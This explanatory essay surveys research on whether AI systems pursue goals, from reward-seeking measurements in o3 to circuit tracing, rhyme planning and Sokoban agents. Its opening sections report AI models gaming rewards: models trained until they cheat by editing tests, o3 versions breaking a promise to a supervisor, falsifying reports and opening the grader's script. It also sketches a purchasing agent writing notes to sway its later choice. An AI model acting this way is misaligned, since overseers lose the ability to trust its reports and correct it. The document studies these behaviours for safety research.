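Reinforcement learning uses a grader, usually an automated process, to score the model's outputs. A model trained this way might learn to do what users want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both aims lead to the same behaviour, just as reaching the exit and reaching the corner did in the maze. To tell which aim the model has learned, researchers need a case in which the model believes the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

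Researchers could set the user's wishes against the grader's by describing the grader's wishes in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that this sometimes works. The researchers asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for an odd number, while stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model answered 4, according to their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. But models often notice that such a prompt is a test. One sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that, so its apparent loyalty to the user was an attempt to earn reward.

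Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the information into the model's weights, using thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that described what the grader rewards. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, because the model might simply have copied the behaviour.

Teaching the model only about the grader's preferences was not enough to show that it was trying to please the grader. If it learned that the grader liked list comprehensions, Python's compact syntax for building lists, and started using them instead of loops, it might have inferred that users liked them too and be trying to please them instead. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in an early experiment, where they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and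 started writing comprehensions.

The solution was to give the two parties opposite wishes and train two copies of the model. Copy 1 learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and copy 2 learns the reverse. Different aims then produce different patterns:

| What drives the model | Copy 1 writes | Copy 2 writes |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the grader | Comprehensions | Loops |
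| Pleasing users | Loops | Comprehensions |
| A habit of using comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions |

The measure is the rate of comprehensions in copy 1 minus the rate in copy 2. A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. A habit of using comprehensions raises both rates equally, so it cancels out.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They had trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because that training had not worked very well. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding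 tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favour was larger, rising from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on coding style. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

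A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it cannot complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
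| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it learned anything from the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. The large gap therefore arose mainly because it became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

Later versions might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found that they did not adequately account for the change. But training could also have strengthened a routine that retrieves information about how graders score this kind of work and produces a matching answer. That would be enough to produce the gap, even without a wider aim of getting high scores.

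*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a post by one of the study's co-authors, draws a related distinction between reward-hacking and reward-seeking. A model is reward-hacking if it gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend, and reward-seeking if it reasons about what would get high reward and acts on that. A well-known game-playing AI that steered its boat in circles for reward was only reward-hacking, since it had no concept of reward. Some o3 versions not only matched a style they had learned about but also, on certain tests, searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of runs. An aim of satisfying the grader would explain both behaviours, whereas a function-level explanation might need a separate habit for each.

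Even if the late version aims to please the grader, the experiment does not show why. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses o3's reasoning at the end of the same kind of training and concludes that we cannot tell which of the two applies.

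The rise also comes from a single training run. vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on this model. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret.

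### Which training favours reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies the training pressures behind these changes so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study reward-seeking and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

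In the toy model, enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Suppose training rewards 1,000 attempts at one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task could be rewarded all 1,000 times, and so could reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward. If the 1,000 attempts are instead spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick can be rewarded only 10 times, while the general strategy can still be rewarded 1,000 times.

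But doing what the user asked also works in many environments, so variety gives reward-seeking an advantage over narrow tricks but not over honest effort. Reward-seeking gains on honest effort when the grader makes mistakes, because a model that does what the grader rewards will then earn rewards that a model serving the user misses. A trait can also spread without being an aim. A habit of opening test files before writing any code could become more common in the same way if it helps on many kinds of task. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on a few kinds of task and one on many, and comparing their grader gaps.

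## Circuits in language models and whether they contain intentions

Behaviour alone could not show whether o3 was trying to please its grader or just following a routine. These explanations differ in the steps between the prompt and the answer. Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic researchers published in March 2025, reveals some of those steps for one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The researchers used it to study a model that picks candidate rhyming words before starting a line, then writes towards one of them, which sounds much like having an intention.

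### How circuit tracing works

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token separately. A neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, so a wiring diagram of the neurons would be accurate but almost unreadable. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) therefore replaces the neurons with features that people can label.

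They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a model's activations, a transcoder learns to do an MLP's job. It receives what goes into the MLP and has to predict what comes out, using a large stock of features. Training penalises active features, so the transcoder learns to use only a few at a time. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The estimated output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

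ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>k≤ℓ</sub> W<sub>k→ℓ</sub> a<sub>k</sub>

where a<sub>k</sub> lists how active each feature at layer k is, and W<sub>k→ℓ</sub> contains the weights that determine what those features add at layer ℓ.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer language model, leaving out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. The replacement model is too unreliable to explain a particular answer, partly because errors compound across layers.

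They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the gap between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate, and add that gap back in as an error term. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine where each token takes information from, and hold them fixed. The local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms would guarantee this match however bad the features were, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

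With attention fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up, and researchers can draw them as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub> × w<sub>s→t</sub>

where a<sub>s</sub> is how active s is and w<sub>s→t</sub> is how strongly each unit of that activity affects t on this prompt. If s has an activation of 3 and w<sub>s→t</sub> is 0.5, s contributes 1.5 to t.

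The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. That still leaves hundreds of nodes, so researchers label them and manually group those that have the same role.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also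 contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels and groups before running these tests, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

This is a good function-level explanation. It predicts what will happen if someone changes an intermediate step, and readers can follow it without asking what the model wants. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

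### The rabbit couplet

To study planning, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could write such a line by improvising, choosing sensible words one at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the last word first and write a line that leads there. When the researchers traced the word "rabbit" backwards, they found important parts of the circuit on the line break after "grab it", before the second line existed. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit", and these features promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected improvisation, since models learn to predict one token at a time.

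The researchers then changed the features on the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from a different poem, "green" became a likely last word. The same change at any other token had no effect on the ending.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The researchers traced "like" back to the rabbit features through features that are active before comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model produced a different transition that could lead to "habit".

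"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in about half of the poems examined. The transcoder may lack the right features for the other half, or the model may not always plan. Injecting "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems made the model end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

Othello-GPT represented the board without needing to represent winning. The rabbit feature comes closer to what Fodor asks for, because it represents something that has not happened yet and steers the model towards it. However, it is less clear that the model is trying to write a rhyming couplet. In the published samples, it wrote fluently towards whichever word the researchers had injected, even though this broke the rhyme, and nothing in them suggests that it tried to restore the rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "gentle light", the model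 with "green" injected wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This result does not rule out that the model aims to rhyme. If a surgeon could replace one of a person's intentions with another, the person might well carry out the new one, and we would not conclude that people have no aims. But the experiment is better evidence for a goal that lasts one line than for a goal of writing good verse. To learn about the larger goal, researchers could change the request instead of the features, for example by asking for a poem that must not rhyme, and see which candidate words appear at the line break.

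### Looking for plans in other models

Claude's weights are not public, and training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing power. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used simpler methods to look for planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The paper distinguishes forward planning, in which a model forms a representation of a later word, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

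To test whether language models plan ahead, researchers had a language model write first lines for ten families of rhymes. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with, for example, "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5. Adding this vector at a single token should make the model end the next line with a word like "rain" instead of "trick". With the vector added, most of the models produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhyme with the first line.

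Backward planning needs a different test, because a model could rhyme by writing its usual line and changing only the last word. Maar and colleagues deleted the last word from second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick" and asked the model to complete them without seeing the first line. If the earlier words had been leading up to the rhyme, the model should produce a rhyming word more often than chance, and all 23 models did. When the researchers had steered the line towards another rhyme, the models produced that rhyme at close to the normal rate. Steering Gemma 2 9B from "-ing" to "-ight", for instance, changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

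A second set of experiments used questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering at the end of the question changed both the answer and the article before it, again in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present even in models with 1 billion parameters.

That conclusion is too strong for rhymes if planning means choosing a word in advance. Steering at the last word of the first line affected all the models, but the activations there also record how that word sounds. Steering may just make the model treat "wing" as if it rhymed with "light". The model could then use that sound each time it writes a word, without having chosen an ending. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, and steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

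*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar divide in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Probes could detect the upcoming rhyme at the line break in all three, and more easily in larger models. But patching showed that only Gemma 3 27B relied on this information. In that model, control over the rhyme moved from the rhyming word to the line break around layer 30.

A stricter definition of planning produces a more modest result. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines planning as having a representation that causes a specific later word or concept and shapes the preceding text to fit it. In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the models that planned had features for a word such as "accountant", which made them write "an" rather than "a". With couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far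 ahead. In *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, steering a model towards a word could elicit some planning, and more in larger models.

For Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues also traced how the plan influences the words in between. They copied the activations of just two attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, from a steered run into a normal one. In four couplets, this recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering. The two heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. They contribute little when the model answers questions, so a model can plan in both tasks without using the same mechanism for both.

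### Function vectors

Another candidate for an intention represents a procedure rather than a word. If a prompt contains "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will probably continue with "down" without being told to give opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues found that a few attention heads contribute much of a model's ability to do tasks like this. For each task, they averaged each of those heads' outputs over many prompts and added the averages together to get a single vector, called a function vector. When they injected the vector for opposites while a model was processing the single word "common", the model answered "rare".

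A function vector works on words that were not in the examples, but it seems to depend on the format of the questions it came from. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals, and presented each as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. In four models from the Llama and Qwen families, the vector from open questions and the vector from multiple-choice questions pointed in nearly unrelated directions, even for the same relation.

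The researchers also looked for heads that produced similar outputs for the same relation, regardless of format, and combined these into "concept vectors". At most one head ranked in the top ten of both groups.

They then gave the models ambiguous prompts that mixed examples of opposites with translations into French, ending with a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B on its own was most likely to start the French translation, and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The researchers injected vectors for "opposite" and recorded which token gained the most probability:

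| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in *sucré*, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions mainly made the model start an answer in the multiple-choice format. So the state that triggers the procedure also encodes the answer's format. The concept vectors come closer to representing "give the opposite", but they generally had a smaller effect than the function vectors when the formats matched, and almost none without examples in the prompt.

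Saying that the model is trying to give opposites describes what it does in all three formats. But Opiełka and colleagues found no single internal state that both represents the relation in a general way and has most of the causal effect on the model's answers. Chalmers's argument for attributing goals applies here, because quite different computations can share nothing except what they achieve. However, a researcher who tried to detect the goal by looking for one known vector would miss it whenever the format changed.

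### Williams's five criteria

The philosopher Iwan Williams has used five criteria to compare function vectors and the features in the couplet with human intentions. He explains the criteria in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, drawing heavily on Bratman's theory of planning. Williams does not claim that the criteria define intentions, and he expects that a state could meet some but not others.

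An intention should have a directive function, which distinguishes it from a belief. If the fridge turns out to be empty, someone who believes there is beer in it should drop the belief, while someone who intends there to be beer in it should go and buy some. Williams thinks both kinds of state in language models pass this test at first sight, since activating them produces the corresponding output, but he sees two complications.

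The first concerns what counts as a function. On the causal-role account, the rabbit feature has the function of directing the model's output because it helps produce a line ending in "rabbit". On the selected-effects account, it has that function only if training kept it because it directs the output. That is doubtful for a model trained only to predict the next token of existing texts, because it wrote nothing during training. In reinforcement learning, models do write, and training reinforces what leads to good results. Williams therefore suggests that these states may have the function of directing behaviour in some language models but not in others.

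The other complication is that a model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a feature active at that stage may only describe the text. A person reading the carrot couplet might guess that the next line will end in "rabbit" and so expect a comparison earlier in the line. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the model does more than predict its own output, because it considers several endings and favouring one changes what it writes. But changing a reader's guess about the ending would also change the words they expected before it. When a model writes by sampling from its own predictions, expecting a word has much the same effects as aiming for it.

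A prediction and an intention should differ in how the model responds when its line is disrupted. Researchers could let the model settle on "rabbit" and then insert the words "His hunger was a powerful" into its line. The model should switch to "habit" if the feature is a prediction, but if the feature is more like an intention, it should try to get back to "rabbit", perhaps by adding a clause.

Intentions can also concern distant outcomes, since people intend both to click their fingers now and to retire in thirty years. Williams finds some range in models too, although Friedman and Duede give the distance in his examples as at least ten tokens, about a line of verse. This shows that a model can represent an outcome before reaching it, but it is little help in deciding whether a model could keep an aim for a week. The findings on Qwen3 suggest that many models do not represent outcomes even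 a line ahead.

The third criterion is abstraction. An intention can be specific, as when a dancer intends an exact sequence of movements, or abstract, as when someone intends to get a well-paid job without specifying which job or how to get it. Williams considers the evidence for abstraction fairly strong. A feature for "rhymes with it" does not specify which word to use, and a function vector for opposites does not specify which opposite to give. The experiments by Opiełka and colleagues show that these vectors are tied to the format of the question, which weakens the case for function vectors but not the case for rhyme features.

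Williams finds the models least like people in their lack of commitment. An intention settles a question, so someone who wants both to eat a chocolate cake and to lose weight must eventually stop wavering and choose. It is also stable, in that people do not drop a plan without a reason. In the couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together and both influence the words that follow. The model then assigns a probability to each possible last word and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it might write "rabbit" seven times out of ten. Williams takes this to mean that the model is biased towards an outcome but not committed to one.

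Friedman and Duede doubt in general that researchers can identify mental states by examining representations in isolation, but they reply that people also often pursue one plan in a way that leaves another available, because they know that things may go wrong. Someone driving to the airport might choose the road that passes the railway station. The fallback affects the route, but the person is still committed to flying. An active feature for "habit" is therefore compatible with a commitment to "rabbit".

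The reply shows that Williams cannot infer a lack of commitment just from two features being active. But a fallback is for when the first plan fails, and the driver does not take the train one day in three when the road is clear. If the model writes "habit" only after its earlier words have made "rabbit" awkward, it is behaving like a planner with a fallback. If it has written a line that suits both endings and picks one at random, its first plan has not failed, and it is not like the driver. Researchers could check this by having the model complete the same unfinished line many times and comparing how often it switches to "habit" when "rabbit" still fits and when it does not.

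Resistance to reconsideration is harder to assess. A transformer computes the activations at the line break once, and later tokens can read them but not change them, so a plan stored there persists while the model writes the rest of the line. This persistence comes from how transformers store information, and later layers don't have to use the plan, so it is weak evidence of whether the model would stick to it.

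The last criterion is that intentions take part in further planning. Someone who intends to go on holiday has to choose a place and buy tickets, and cannot also intend to be at work that week. Williams thinks the couplet is fairly strong evidence of this. The aim of rhyming with "it" activates "rabbit" and "habit" as suitable means, and the chosen word then constrains the words that lead to it. Researchers studying function vectors have not looked for such relations. The constraints in the model are weaker than those between human intentions, because its features make incompatible options less likely without excluding them.

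Williams concludes that language models contain states that resemble intentions in some important respects and differ in others, and he doubts that there is a simple yes or no answer to whether they are intentions. Judging each respect separately is more useful for predicting what a model will do than a single answer would be. A state that is directive but uncommitted will influence behaviour without guaranteeing a particular outcome, so a researcher who found a feature for favouring one supplier should expect a bias across many contracts, not the same choice every time.

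### Rival circuits

Any claim about intentions in these circuits depends on whether the circuits are real. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Some interventions also work only at unnatural strengths. To turn a request for an antonym into one for a synonym, the researchers had to make the synonym features six times as active as normal.

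Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem: the local replacement model can produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to every later layer, so the transcoder can represent a chain of several steps as a few direct contributions that add up to the same result. The graph would then be missing steps that the original model takes.

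Even with more data, several explanations may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from the algorithm instead of the circuit did not help, because several algorithms could match the same network and a single algorithm could match it in different places.

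For some purposes, it doesn't matter which of several equally good circuits we choose. Someone who wants to stop a model from ending lines with "rabbit" can use any circuit that predicts the effect of the change. The choice matters more when we are deciding whether the model has a goal in Fodor's sense. If one circuit contains a state that represents the outcome and brings it about, and an equally good circuit does not, the answer depends on which one we choose.

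In the couplet, it is more likely that the model planned where to put "rabbit" than that the feature only set a topic for it to write about. A topic alone would not explain why the injected word itself came last in 70% of cases, or why the feature depends on the sound of the previous line. One published sample does fit the topic explanation quite well, since the model ended a line with "a timid hare" when "rabbit" was injected. These results come from interventions on a single model.

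### Long runs

An attribution graph explains why a model produced one token in one context. An agent that takes 50 steps and writes 500 tokens per step produces 25,000 tokens, each with its own graph. Even if researchers could read them all, the graphs would not show what the steps had in common, which an agent-level explanation is supposed to show.

Tracing is even harder when an agent saves notes for itself. Suppose the purchasing model writes in the morning that a rival supplier is unreliable, then reads that note in the afternoon before recommending its favourite. A graph of the recommendation would lead back to the words of the note and stop there, because they are part of the prompt. On that evidence, the model responded sensibly to the information it had. To find out whether it wrote the note to influence its later decision, researchers would have to trace the note as well, and they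 would first need a reason to suspect that note among everything else the model had written. Emails from suppliers and results from other programs would interrupt the trace in the same way.

Safety researchers mostly care about aims that would last through such a run. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters, so finding no sign of a dangerous aim is only weak evidence that the model has none. Networks that play games are easier to study because the whole environment is known and researchers can compare a plan they find inside the network with the moves that follow.

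## Looking for goals, maps and plans inside agents

Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese among the 128 about halfway through their maze network. They could often redirect the network by raising a single activation in one of these channels.

To measure how well these channels controlled the network, they removed the cheese, picked a target square and calculated the typical probability that the network would take each correct step towards it. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this probability averaged 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all eleven. The network was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner, which suggests that it still tended to head for that corner after the edits.

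They also ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it did not make the network any more likely to. If the difference controlled how strongly the network seeks cheese, both changes should work. But subtracting it often has the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, and adding it may do nothing because the network already represents the cheese as present. The channels therefore look more like a representation of the maze than of a goal. Mini and colleagues call them goal representations, but the step that turns information about the cheese into a move towards it must come later in the network.

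### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two studies examined networks that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the rules and no built-in procedure for looking ahead. These networks have a memory laid out like the board, which they update several times before each move. They solve more puzzles when they are made to wait before starting.

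Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its moves accordingly. They trained linear probes to predict, from the network's memory of one square, whether it would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some examples the network dropped a direct route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one. When the network had to stand still for five steps, the decoded routes became more accurate.

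To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the network took the short route. They then edited its memory, adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success only if the network took the long route and still solved the level. For comparison, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

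| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Box goes the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits changed the steps the models took towards their goals, but not the goals themselves. In the rhyming experiments, researchers injected a new word into a language model, and it wrote towards that word even when this broke the rhyme. The Sokoban network took the detour and still got every box onto a target, partly because the researchers had designed levels where the detour led to a solution.

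Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plans in a network of the same design can be read without probes. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box on that square to the right. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as holding paths. When they stopped these channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

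The researchers could then read from the weights how the network builds a plan. Boxes and targets each start a short piece of path. Other weights copy activity from one square to the next in the direction of the push, so the pieces grow until they meet. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and cancel it, leaving room for an alternative. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. The researchers also used this understanding to make the network work on larger boards. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 board when they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong.

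For this one game, the function-level explanation comes close to an agent-level one. It includes what the network represents as true (where the walls are and what a push does), an outcome (a box on a target) and a process that selects moves because they lead to that outcome. A network that only subtracted column numbers would get stuck at a wall. From this explanation, we can predict that the network will take a detour and understand how it finds one. Bush and colleagues saw the network adjust its route this way in levels where walls appeared and disappeared. This would meet both Dennett's requirement of a predictive pattern and Fodor's requirement of an internal state that represents an outcome and helps bring it about.

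Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network normally takes short routes because their pieces meet first, and that the strength of a path does not depend on its length. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes. Someone who had only watched it play would have predicted the shorter one, and might have thought the network was trying to save steps, since training deducts 0.1 points for each step.

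Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found an agentic mesa-optimizer, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for an internal search is good, and they also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained from different starting points. But the search serves a single goal that training built into the weights. They also claim that the path channels work like a value function, scoring how good each move is, but this claim is looser, and they list several ways the comparison fails.

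Their results also give a reason for caution about probes. Direct edits to the box channels changed the network's next move to the intended one in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probe-based edits. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. In a language model, researchers usually have no labelled channels to check a probe against.

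### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B to navigate their text grids in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open rooms to mazes. The model always made an optimal move in open rooms and did so 66.6% of the time in mazes. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest.

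Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the agent relying on simple habits such as favouring "up" and "right", which would work in some orientations and fail in others. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding cells until the agent came near them, but it then backtracked needlessly and walked into walls. They left those grids out because they could not tell whether the agent was unable to reach the goal or was not trying to reach it.

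In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time, which is decent evidence of goal-directedness because the key was useful only for reaching the goal. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It succeeded on 71.4% of these grids, compared with 75.5% of the same grids without a key.

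Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, but the prompt is another possible source. It included an explanation of what keys do, even when there was no door, and a line marked as important stating that the model had to pick up the key before it could open the door. The model may have had a second aim of collecting keys, a mistaken belief that it needed this one, or only a tendency to move towards things that the prompt emphasised. Removing that passage from the prompt, or replacing the key with an object that has no such associations, would help separate these explanations.

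### Reading a map from the activations

To find out how the model represents the grid, Arghal and colleagues next trained a probe on activations from the few tokens between the prompt and the model's reasoning. The probe also receives a cell's coordinates and classifies the cell as the agent, the goal, wall, open space or outside the grid. Applying it to every cell produces a map.

The maps were most accurate for 11 by 11 grids, where the probe classified 75.7% of cells correctly. Depending on grid size, it found 83% to 99% of the goals and 72% to 100% of the agents, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as goals or agents. Its single best guess for the position of the goal or the agent was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls.

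This probe was a small neural network. A linear probe reached only 39.1%, from which Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. That doesn't follow, because the linear probe can only add a contribution from the activations to a contribution from the coordinates. On any one grid, all the cells it gives the same label must therefore form a single block without gaps. It could not label scattered walls correctly even if the activations encoded each wall linearly. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test. In Sokoban, where each square has its own place in the network's memory, linear probes worked well.

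### Judging moves by the map

Arghal and colleagues judged the model's moves against the decoded map by taking the probe's most likely positions for the agent and the goal and working out the best moves from there. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were errors on the true grid.

If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit the map better than they fit the true grid. They fit it worse, since 86.9% were optimal on the true grid. Arghal and colleagues also did the reverse calculation, counting how many moves that were wrong on the map were right on the true grid:

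| Grids | Optimal on the true grid | Optimal on the map | True errors that the map excuses | Map errors that the true grid excuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% | 86.6% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% | 61.1% |
| Open rooms | 100% | 94.6% | (no errors) | 100% |
| Mazes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% | 60.9% |

In open rooms, the model made no mistakes, yet 5.4% of its moves were wrong on the decoded map. The probe must have misplaced something that the model had located well enough to move correctly. So when a wrong move on a harder grid is correct on the decoded map, either the model had the layout wrong in the same way, or the probe made a mistake that happened to match the move. Researchers could estimate how often such chance matches occur by randomly distorting the true grid as much as the probe does and counting how many of the wrong moves are correct on the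 distorted maps. Only matches on the decoded maps beyond that number would suggest that the model shares the probe's mistakes.

Arghal and colleagues attribute the poor fit to choosing one position each for the agent and the goal when the decoded map is fuzzy. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions for each, the moves fitted the decoded map better than they fitted the true grid. They take this to mean that the model plans under uncertainty about where things are. That may be right, but more candidates also give any move more chances to count as optimal, so the comparison needs the same kind of control.

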